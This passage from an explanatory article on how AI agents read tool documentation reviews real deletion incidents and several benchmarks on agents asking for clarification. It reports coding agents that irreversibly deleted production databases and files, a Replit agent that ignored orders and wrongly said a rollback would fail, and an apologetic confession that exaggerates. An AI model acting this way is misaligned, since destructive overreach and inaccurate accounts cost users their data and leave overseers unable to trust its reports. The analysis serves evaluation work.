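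It's less clear what the agent's mistake was. It may have correctly identified a staging volume without knowing that production shared it, or it may have mistaken a production volume's ID for a staging volume's. Clearer documentation could prevent the first mistake, but no reference page can list which of a customer's volumes hold live data. The API has a call that looks up a volume's details in a given environment, and using it might have revealed either mistake.

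Knowing the deletion was permanent should have been enough to make the agent check, for the same reason as in the earlier example of archiving a project.

Narrower permissions or a confirmation step would probably have prevented the loss, no matter how the agent read the documentation. Crane wants destructive calls to require a confirmation that an agent can't complete by itself, such as one by text message. Within days, Railway instead extended the dashboard's 48-hour deletion delay to the API. The delay lets customers' existing scripts run without a person confirming each step, but it helps only if somebody notices the deletion in time.

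### The agent's confession

After the deletion, Crane asked the agent for its reason. The agent answered that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging, and that it hadn't verified this or read Railway's documentation. This answer is weak evidence of what led to the deletion, though Crane presents it as a confession.

A language model writes an explanation as it writes any other text, by continuing from what is in its context. When the agent wrote its confession, the context presumably contained the project's rules, the command and the news that production data was gone. Anyone with the same transcript could have written a similar confession. The agent might well have written it even if a guess about staging had not affected its decision, especially since an apology is a natural response to an upset user's question.

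Some of what the agent wrote could be confirmed from other evidence. If the session log contained no request for a Railway page, we would know that the agent hadn't opened one during the task. It's harder to establish what it believed about staging. Any reasoning it wrote before the call would be imperfect evidence, but better than the confession, because the agent didn't yet know the outcome. Crane's post includes only the command and the later explanation. When Tom's Hardware reported the recovery in *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026), it had seen no statement from Cursor or Anthropic about their part in the incident.

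The confession also seems to exaggerate. The agent wrote that it had violated every principle it was given, and quoted a rule against running "destructive/irreversible git commands" unless the user requests them. Deleting a volume isn't a git command, so the rule didn't literally apply. The agent argued that the rule should have applied anyway, because deleting a volume is far worse than the commands it covers. This is a sensible reading of the rule's purpose, but the agent gave it only after the deletion, so it doesn't show whether the agent had considered the rule beforehand and read it literally, or hadn't considered it at all.

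An agent can also be wrong about a tool when it explains an accident. In July 2025, Replit's coding agent deleted a database belonging to a user, Jason Lemkin. Fortune (2025) reports that the agent then told Lemkin that a rollback, which restores an earlier state, wouldn't work in this case. Lemkin recovered the data anyway. If he had believed the agent, he might have given up on data he could still restore.

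The causes of the Replit case are only partly clear. Lemkin complained that the agent had ignored all his orders, so the deletion looks more like disobedience than a wrong belief about a tool. The agent had permission to delete the database, and no confirmation step stopped it. Lemkin suspected that the agent had either made up its false statement about rollback or not known about the available recovery options. Only the second explanation would fit unread or missing documentation.

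Later summaries of an incident can add causes that the original report doesn't support. The AI-generated text of OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) attributes the deletion to the agent "misinterpreting a routine task". Crane's original account doesn't mention a misinterpretation. He describes an agent that ran into an obstacle during the task and chose a drastic way around it. A researcher counting misreadings from such summaries would probably include this case.

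### 48,000 files and a Windows link

In September 2026, a developer reported that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had deleted 48,218 files from a live project in 103 seconds. According to *Un agent IA Claude Code aurait supprimé en seulement 103 secondes*, an article on the French site Developpez.com, the agent had written a cleanup script that failed to recognise certain Windows links. SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions* identifies these links as junctions, which look like folders but point to folders elsewhere. A script that treats a junction as an ordinary folder can therefore delete files outside the folder it was supposed to clean.

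The script also damaged the project's local Git data, which a developer would normally use to restore deleted files.

If this explanation is right, the case is closer to the API misuse discussed earlier than to a misread reference page, because the agent wrote code that relied on a false assumption about how the system behaves. The agent may never have consulted the documentation on junctions, may have misunderstood it, or may have known how junctions work and forgotten to handle them, and any of these would produce the same script and the same loss.

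Excessive permissions contributed to the incident, because a cleanup script could delete files throughout a live project. A confirmation step might not have helped much, since the developer would have had to notice a missing check for junctions, which is harder than noticing that a command deletes a database. Listing the files before deleting them would have been more useful, because 48,218 files is far more than a cleanup would be expected to delete.

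The evidence for this explanation is thin. TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’* traces the story to a Reddit post that is no longer available, so several articles giving the same cause may all rely on one developer's diagnosis. It is plausible, because junctions are a familiar hazard for programs that delete folders, but outsiders can no longer check it against the post.

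### Problems that developers report

Cases like these attract attention because the losses are dramatic. Issue trackers, where developers report software faults, also contain ordinary problems. For *Understanding Issues, Causes and Solutions in Open-Source LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, Rehman, Kashif and colleagues (2026) collected 22,848 closed issues from 21 open-source projects in which several agents work together, including AutoGen, CrewAI and MetaGPT. They classified the problems, causes and solutions in the 944 issues that concerned multi-agent systems.

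The most common problems were in coordinating the agents (orchestration) and carrying out their steps (execution). The most frequent causes were faults in workflows, tool integration and memory. Documentation isn't among these leading causes, which suggests that developers of such systems spend more time on the software around the agents than on the text the agents read.

However, a misreading can be counted under another category. In the paper's opening example, from CrewAI, a manager agent passed a structured object where the schema required plain text. Rehman and colleagues classify this as an orchestration and execution issue, and the developer proposed enforcing one message format. But the schema already specified the type, so the failure could equally count as a misreading. If documentation issues made up a small share of such a classification, that wouldn't show that agents rarely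 misread their tools.

The study excluded problems with single agents, although a single agent can misread a tool description as easily as a group can. It included only projects with at least 3,000 stars, GitHub's measure of popularity, and at least 100 closed issues. People who report problems to these projects are mostly building or adapting agent software. A shop whose agent misapplies the refund policy would have little reason to report it there.

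Deciding which issues were relevant also required judgement. In a trial with 500 issues, two researchers identified 102 as multi-agent problems and a language model identified 110. The two sets of labels disagreed on 48 issues, which means the model missed 20 of the researchers' 102 and added 28 others.

### Why cases don't add up to a rate

Collecting more incidents doesn't show how often they happen. In *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes Company's Entire Database, Admits to Violating Guardrails*, Chandler cites the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, which counted 698 cases between October 2025 and March 2026 in which an AI agent or bot took covert, deceptive or unrequested actions. Chandler presents this as evidence that such behaviour has increased. It may have, but the count would also rise if people used more agents or reported a larger share of incidents.

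Calculating a failure rate requires knowing how many times an agent could have made the mistake. If agents sent Railway 100,000 requests to delete a volume in April and one destroyed the wrong data, the failure rate would be far lower than if they had sent ten, but Crane's post would read the same in either case. Issue trackers have a similar limitation, since a category's share of reported problems doesn't measure how common it is among agents' actions.

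Incident reports don't allow fair comparisons either. Crane emphasises that PocketOS was using an expensive, leading model with explicit safety rules. Neither was enough to prevent the deletion, but we can't tell from this incident whether another model would have behaved better, or how often an engineer with the same token and deadline would have made the same mistake. The customer's loss of a volume on 13 April shows that the API was dangerous even without an agent, but two cases can't establish which kind of user was at greater risk.

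Reports also can't include failures that nobody noticed. PocketOS's loss was impossible to overlook because people were standing at rental counters without a booking. When a live service silently ignores a search filter, as in the SilentProbe tests, the user gets a plausible answer and sees nothing to report. If agents regularly put urgent tasks at the bottom of people's to-do lists, most of those users would probably blame their own forgetfulness for a missed task.

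## How faithful reading can be measured

Most of the studies described so far score an agent by whether it completed its task. That is a poor measure of reading, because an agent can complete a task without using the documentation. If a to-do service treats 1 as the highest priority, an agent that always sends 1 for urgent tasks will succeed whether or not it has read the description.

Xu and colleagues ran each task on two versions of a service and found that this effect can be large. When the documentation gave only the range of priorities, agents without experience succeeded in 49% of runs on one version and 71% on the other, although the text was the same for both and didn't contain the answer. For the length of an event, they succeeded in every run when the service counted in minutes and in 17% when it counted in seconds, so they would have had a perfect score on a benchmark that used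 only minutes.

### Changing the text and the tool together

A fairer test uses two versions of the documentation that contradict each other. In this invented example, a user asks an agent to add "renew passport" with the highest priority. In version A, the documentation gives 1 as the highest priority, and the tool works that way. Version B is identical except that the documentation gives 4 as the highest priority and the tester has changed the tool to match.

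Let a be the share of runs in version A in which the agent sends 1, and b the share in version B in which it sends 1. The agent's responsiveness to the text is

a − b

If it always sends either 1 or 4, it succeeds in a share a of the runs on version A and 1 − b on version B. Its success averaged over both versions is therefore

(a + 1 − b) / 2 = (1 + a − b) / 2

| Agent | a | b | Success on version A alone | Success on both | Responsiveness |
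|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always sends 1 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 50% | 0 |
| Picks 1 or 4 at random | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 0 |
| Follows the text in 60% of runs, otherwise sends 1 | 100% | 40% | 100% | 80% | 0.6 |
| Always follows the text | 100% | 0% | 100% | 100% | 1 |

Version A alone can't distinguish three of these four agents.

Responsiveness also has a simple interpretation. Suppose an agent follows the text in a share q of its runs, and otherwise falls back on a default of sending 1 with probability d. Then

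a = q + (1 − q)d and b = (1 − q)d, so a − b = q

The default cancels out, and what remains is the share of runs in which the text determined the agent's choice.

If the text doesn't specify the meaning, q has to be 0, and the first call should be right in half of the runs across both versions. Xu and colleagues found close to this. With incomplete documentation and no experience, 47% of first calls used the other version's meaning. Final success was still 63%, largely because some agents read back what the service had stored and corrected it. A measure of responsiveness should therefore use the agent's first call, since the final result also depends on how well the agent checks its work.

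With complete documentation, agents without experience succeeded at 97% of the priority tasks. This corresponds to a responsiveness of about 0.94 if few of those successes came from later corrections.

The test needs a few controls:

- The tool has to change with the text. When Chen and colleagues put false function names into the documentation and left the libraries unchanged, a model did better by ignoring what it read.
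- The agent's history has to be the same in both versions. In Xu and colleagues' tests, outdated experience always contradicted the current text, and on the priority scale every first call followed the experience. The formula would give a responsiveness of −1, although the agents weren't reading the text backwards.
- Some requests should ask for the lowest priority. An agent might simply copy whichever number the sentence mentions. After "4 is the highest", it would then send 4 for a task that should get 1.

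Chance matters here too. With n runs per version, the standard error of a − b is

√( a(1 − a)/n + b(1 − b)/n )

For a = 0.9, b = 0.3 and 50 runs per version, the standard error is about 0.08, so a measured responsiveness of 0.6 could reflect a true value between about 0.45 and 0.75.

High responsiveness isn't always good, because an agent that believes everything it reads will score 1 but will also make errors when it follows an outdated skill file. A tester could put the same sentence on a current reference page in some runs and in an old skill file in others. A good reader should respond less to the sentence when it appears in the skill file.

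### When the text doesn't settle the question

Measuring responsiveness only makes sense where the text answers the question. If it leaves the question open, a benchmark with one expected answer counts other defensible readings as errors, so Cao recommends accepting several outcomes. Testers first have to find these open passages, which they can do by giving the same text to several readers and seeing whether they disagree.

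Luxi He and colleagues developed this method in *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence*. They start from a set of "reasonable interpreters", each of which reads a rule and a case and decides whether the case complies. If P(y) is the share of interpreters that reach verdict y, their disagreement is the entropy of the verdicts:

D = −Σ P(y) log₂ P(y)

With five interpreters and two possible verdicts, there are three possible values:

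| Verdicts | Entropy |
|---|---|
| 5 to 0 | 0 |
| 4 to 1 | 0.72 |
| 3 to 2 | 0.97 |

The interpreters were five open models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families. The rules were 56 principles from a published constitution for Anthropic's Claude, reworded as requirements such as "Your response must minimize overall threats to humanity." The cases came from WildChat, a collection of real conversations between people and chatbots. The researchers set aside 5,000 conversations for testing and used 1,000 of those to compare all 56 rules.

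For 20 of the rules, at least one model disagreed with the others in more than half of the conversations. For two of those rules, including one that requires a response to show a desire solely for humanity's benefit, this happened in more than 85% of conversations.

The researchers then tried to reduce the disagreement in two ways. The first was to tell the models how to read the rules, using 12 strategies based on legal practice. Two were general: a narrow approach that resembles literal reading and a broad one that resembles purposive reading. The other ten came from canons, the rules of thumb that judges use to interpret statutes. The researchers tested the strategies on the five most disputed rules and all 5,000 conversations. For every rule, disagreement was the highest or close to the highest when the models were given no strategy. But no strategy worked for every rule. Many of them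 reduced disagreement over a rule against making assumptions about the user, while only a few did so for the rule about humanity's benefit.

The other way was to rewrite the rules. For this, the researchers used a different panel, which consisted of one model prompted with each of the 12 strategies. A smaller model proposed new wordings, and the researchers favoured those that led to less disagreement. One version of the method also penalised large edits. These are the average entropies on the 5,000 conversations, for the five rules this panel disputed most:

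| Original requirement | Rewritten requirement | Entropy before | Entropy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discourage and oppose torture, slavery and cruelty | Don't promote or condone them | 0.265 | 0.027 |
| Respect everyone's privacy, property and similar rights | Don't infringe on them | 0.345 | 0.096 |
| Respect freedom of thought, expression and religion | Include nothing that violates it | 0.317 | 0.051 |
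| Minimise overall threats to humanity | Prioritise actions that reduce global risks and harm | 0.413 | 0.033 |
| Minimise long-term risks for humanity | Prioritise actions that reduce long-term risks | 0.337 | 0.016 |

For comparison, one dissenter among twelve interpreters in every conversation would give an entropy of 0.41.

Small edits nearly removed the disagreement, but the first three seem to have done so partly by making the rules less demanding. A chatbot's answer about a pasta recipe clearly doesn't promote torture, but interpreters could reasonably differ on whether it discourages and opposes torture. The new wording avoids this question by replacing a duty to act with a ban. Seven people compared the old and new rules, and for each rule in the table most of them found no substantial change in meaning. But an organisation that wanted its chatbot to speak out against torture would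 have lost that requirement. The results also come from a single model playing twelve roles, so other models might still disagree about the new wording.

### Agreement isn't correctness

The researchers acknowledge that consistent judgments may not match what the rule's author intended. This problem can be worse for tool documentation. If a description gives only the range of priorities and all five models assume that 1 is the highest, their disagreement is zero, even though the description doesn't specify the order and the models may all be wrong about the tool.

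Disagreement between models is ambiguous as well, because a weak model may misread a clear sentence, and its error counts the same as a reasonable second reading. Human readers can help separate the two. If ten people all understand a sentence the same way and one model out of five doesn't, the model probably misread it. If the people are divided too, the sentence is probably unclear.

Testers could catch many of the shared defaults by asking models both which value they would send and whether the text makes 1 the highest, makes 4 the highest, or doesn't settle it. Five models that would all send 1 might well choose the third answer if offered it. The difference between the two results would show how often an agent guesses even though it can identify the text as unclear. However, the tests of contradictory instructions showed that recognising a problem when asked is much easier than raising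 it during a task.

### Noticing a gap and asking

Researchers have mostly studied this behaviour with incomplete requests from users. *Learning to Ask* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2024) describes an early benchmark, NoisyToolBench. Ten volunteers wrote requests for 100 tools, and 56% of the faulty requests left out necessary information, such as the time for an alarm. The others were ambiguous, contained an error, or asked for something the tools couldn't do.

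The researchers then built 200 faulty requests and gave each agent separate scores for asking the right question, making the right calls and giving the right answer. They also counted redundant questions and total steps. The table shows results for requests with missing information, before and after the researchers told the model to ask when something was unclear.

| Model | Asked the right question | Made the right calls |
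|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 52% → 90% | 48% → 58% |
| o3-mini | 0% → 78% | 16% → 54% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 10% → 80% | 22% → 52% |

These models are old, but the separate scores are still useful. Without the instruction, o3-mini never asked for the missing information, yet it made the right calls in 16% of cases, so it must have inferred or guessed that information. A benchmark that scored only the calls would have counted those cases as successes.

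Every request in the main test was faulty, so an agent that always asked questions would have done well on the first measure. Testing whether an agent can tell when to ask requires complete requests too. *Ambig-SWE* (Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) used 500 reports of software problems, each in its original form and in a shortened form without many of the details. Agents received one version of a report and could ask a simulated user questions. The researchers varied how strongly the prompt encouraged them to ask.

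The last column below is the rate of asking about shortened reports minus the rate for complete ones. This difference has the same form as responsiveness.

| Model and encouragement to ask | Asked when details were missing | Asked when the report was complete | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4, neutral | 56% | 8% | 48 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4, strong | 82% | 3% | 79 points |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5, moderate | 91% | 24% | 67 points |
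| Claude Sonnet 3.5, strong | 90% | 36% | 54 points |
| Llama 3.1 70B, moderate | 91% | 95% | −4 points |
| Qwen 3 Coder, any | 0% | 0% | 0 points |

Llama almost always asked and Qwen never did, but neither could tell the two kinds of report apart. Both were about 50% accurate, which is no better than chance. Stronger encouragement helped Claude Sonnet 4 but made Claude Sonnet 3.5 ask more unnecessary questions.

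The shortened reports also had fewer code snippets and error messages. An agent could have learned to ask about short reports without noticing what was missing from them. A better comparison would include short reports that are complete and long ones that lack an important detail.

An agent can also ask at the right time and still ask the wrong thing. According to Li, Wu and Meng (2026), in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, models that were only prompted to ask either did so for every query or put vague questions that didn't recover the missing information. Their training method values a question by how much the reply increases the probability that a reference model gives to the correct answer:

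gain = log₂ P(correct answer, with the reply) − log₂ P(correct answer, without it)

If a reply raises this probability from 40% to 80%, the question gained one bit. A polite question whose answer changes nothing gains zero.

*HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (2026) combines timing and relevance in one score, Ask-F1. Each task contains a known number of blockers, meaning pieces of missing information that the agent needs. Precision is the share of the agent's questions that are relevant to a blocker, and recall is the share of blockers that its questions resolve. Then

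Ask-F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose a task has four blockers. An agent that asks one relevant question and resolves one blocker has a precision of 1, a recall of 0.25 and a score of 0.40. An agent that asks fifty questions, four of them relevant, and resolves all four blockers scores 0.15. If it asked only five questions, including the same four relevant ones, it would score 0.89. The score is undefined for a task without blockers, because calculating recall would require dividing by zero, so such tasks need a separate count of unnecessary questions.

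### Newer agents and unstated limits

Tests of newer models suggest that agents still ask for clarification too rarely, particularly about what they are allowed to do. *AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) has seven versions of each of 48 tasks. One version is complete, and each of the others has an ambiguous or missing goal, context or constraint. The changes affect tool descriptions and tool results as well as requests, which makes this benchmark more relevant to documentation than the earlier ones. Five models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and GLM-5.3, ran each version three times in each of four harnesses (the software that manages a model's context and carries out its calls), for a total of 20,160 runs.

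Agents received no reply to their questions. For each run in which an agent asked one, the researchers estimated the effect of a reply by replacing the run's result with the average result of the same model and harness on the complete version.

| What was wrong with the task | Completed | Kept to the constraints | Did both | Did both, if questions had been answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 77.0% | 98.7% | 76.5% | |
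| Goal missing | 13.8% | 92.5% | 12.5% | 36.6% |
| Context missing | 21.0% | 91.9% | 19.4% | 29.1% |
| Constraint ambiguous | 72.3% | 46.6% | 33.7% | 36.8% |
| Constraint missing | 77.5% | 4.7% | 0% | 3.2% |

In the last row, the benchmark scored agents against a constraint that someone had deleted, so an agent that used a tool nothing in its text forbade hadn't misread anything. The row does show that an agent can complete a task with no sign that it has crossed a limit it didn't know about. Being able to ask hardly helped because agents rarely did. The gain of 3.2 points implies that they asked in only about 4% of these runs. Unlike a missing goal, a missing constraint doesn't prevent an agent from working, so nothing prompts it to stop and ask.

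How often agents asked depended greatly on the harness. The average over the six incomplete versions was 26.6% in the NullClaw harness and between 8.5% and 10.7% in the other three, so a low rate of asking may reflect the surrounding software as much as the model. Repeated runs also showed that many of the Codex harness's successes were intermittent, which a single average would hide. Agents in Codex succeeded at least once in three tries in 36.1% of cases but all three times in only 9.7%, compared with 28.1% and 12.1% for NullClaw.

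An agent should also check more carefully when a mistake would be serious. Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Are Guessing*, tested this by changing the instruction while keeping the environment and the correct action fixed. They wrote 32 versions of each of 69 tasks. Some named the exact object to change, and others used phrases like "the old one" that could refer to several objects. Half of the versions placed the action on a shared or live system, where an error would be hard to undo.

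When agents acted, they changed the wrong object or did more than necessary in 55.8% to 67.8% of runs, depending on the agent. Mentioning a live system made them only slightly less likely to act. The researchers also sorted runs without action into questions, refusals and postponements. This distinction is useful because an agent that refuses avoids the damage without showing that it has identified the missing information.

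These benchmarks mostly simulate users who know the answer to the agent's question, but real users may not. Someone who wants to renew a passport knows that it's urgent but probably doesn't know how a to-do service numbers its priorities. Vijayvargiya and colleagues found that one model wasted questions on technical details that users couldn't be expected to know, while the Claude Sonnet models explored the code first and asked only about what they couldn't find. When tool documentation has a gap, searching another page or checking the stored result is often better than asking the user, so a test should give credit for those responses too.

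### What a trace adds

A trace, the record of an agent's calls and their results, can show whether the agent looked anything up before acting and whether it checked the result afterwards. This helps distinguish agents that made the same wrong call for different reasons.

*From Agent Behaviour to Agent-Friendly Documentation* (Gao and Chen, 2026) analysed traces from 557 real coding sessions. Agents read, searched or edited documentation in 56.7% of them, usually without a preceding failure. Instruction files and the agents' own working notes made up 60.5% of these interactions, and API references only 1.3%. Gao and Chen found no case in which an agent explicitly checked code against documentation. After consulting documentation, agents were also less likely to run a test within their next few steps, even when the researchers adjusted for the stage of the work.

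The method behind the 1.3% figure detected only files in the project itself, so the figure does not show that agents ignore API references. The method missed websites, comments inside source code and anything the model had learned in training. It also missed instruction files that the software loaded at the start, unless the agent opened them again.

Xu and colleagues' results include an example of such invisible reading. In 350 runs with outdated experience, at least 55 agents used the current form without searching the documentation, compared with 12 that searched first. Most of the 55 had presumably read the new field or value in the tool definition, which was already in their context. If we counted only searches, we would conclude that these agents hadn't read anything.

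Conversely, opening a page doesn't prove that it influenced the agent. To test influence directly, the researchers behind *Bridge Evidence* (2026) deleted the documents an agent had read during a search, one at a time, and replayed the rest of the run after each deletion. They then checked whether the final answer got worse, whether the next query found less of the relevant evidence, and whether the agent needed more turns. Across 23,322 cases, this measure had a rank correlation of only −0.026 with a static score of each document's usefulness, so how useful a page looks may not show whether it affected the run.

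The same technique would work for tool documentation. After an agent opens a page stating that 4 is the highest priority, a tester could replay the run with that statement deleted or reversed. If the agent still sends 4, the statement probably didn't determine its choice. The tester would need several replays, because the agent might also change its answer by chance.

### What each measure can detect

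| Measure | What it detects | What it can confuse | What it needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task success | Whether the agent got the job done | Reading, a lucky default and a later correction | An expected result |
| Responsiveness of the first call | Whether the text changes what the agent does | Good reading and uncritical obedience | A second version of the text, and a tool changed to match |
| Success with several accepted answers | Actions that no reasonable reading supports | A considered choice and a lucky one | A list of defensible answers |
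| Disagreement between readers | Passages that may be open | Ambiguity and poor reading, or clarity and a shared default | Several models and a human baseline |
| Difference in asking rates, or Ask-F1 | Whether the agent notices a gap | A missing fact and a text that merely looks short | Complete and incomplete versions, and someone who can answer |
| Lookup before the first call | Whether the agent opened a page | Opening a page and using it | A trace, and documentation the agent can search |
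| Check after the call | Whether the agent can catch its own error | Doubt about this call and a general habit | A live tool that returns what it stored |
| Replay with a page removed | Whether the page affected the outcome | The page's effect and chance | A run that testers can repeat from the middle |
| Probe of the tool | Whether the documentation is true | A fault in the text and a fault in the tool | A live tool |

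The last measure in the table tests the documentation rather than the agent, as SilentProbe's three calls do. It belongs there because an agent's call can't be classified without knowing whether the documentation was correct.

### A combined test

No benchmark described here combines all of these measures, but the parts fit together. A test of one fact, such as the direction of a priority scale, could work like this:

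1. Build two versions of the tool, one with 1 as the highest priority and one with 4, and probe both to confirm that they work as intended.
2. Write four kinds of documentation: one that gives the correct direction for the version in use, one that gives only the range, one whose description and reference page contradict each other, and one that was correct before an update.
3. Ask several people what each text establishes, with "can't tell" as a possible answer. Revise any supposedly clear text on which they disagree.
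4. Run the agent on every combination, with requests for both the highest and the lowest priority. In half of the runs, make the action impossible to undo.
5. Record what the agent looked up, whether it asked, its first call, whether it checked the result, and what it told the user.

Where the text is clear and correct, the main score is responsiveness. If the text omits the relevant information or is contradictory, the agent's first call shows its default, and the score is how much more often the agent checks, asks or warns the user than it does with a clear text, so an agent that asks every time would get no credit for asking. With outdated text, the test is whether the agent discovers the error afterwards. The irreversible cases show whether the agent becomes more careful when it can't undo a mistake.

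Separate scores matter because two different agents can have the same success rate. One agent might always send 1, then read back the stored task and correct it if necessary. Another might follow the documentation perfectly but never check the result. With clear and correct documentation, both finish every reversible task correctly, although the first has a responsiveness of 0 and the second a responsiveness of 1. When the documentation omits the needed information, the first still succeeds, while the second is right about half the time. If the action can't be undone, the first fails in half of its runs even with clear documentation.

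The number of runs needed is manageable. Four kinds of text, two tool versions, two requests and two levels of risk make 32 combinations. Testing 20 facts, with five runs of each combination for each fact, would take 3,200 runs per agent, about three times as many as Huang and colleagues used for each pairing of model and harness.

Policy documents are harder to test this way. A tester can write two versions of a refund policy, one with a $50 limit and one with a $500 limit, and measure responsiveness as before. But if the policy doesn't mention broken chairs, no tool can reveal what the shop wants, so someone at the shop has to decide that before the test begins.
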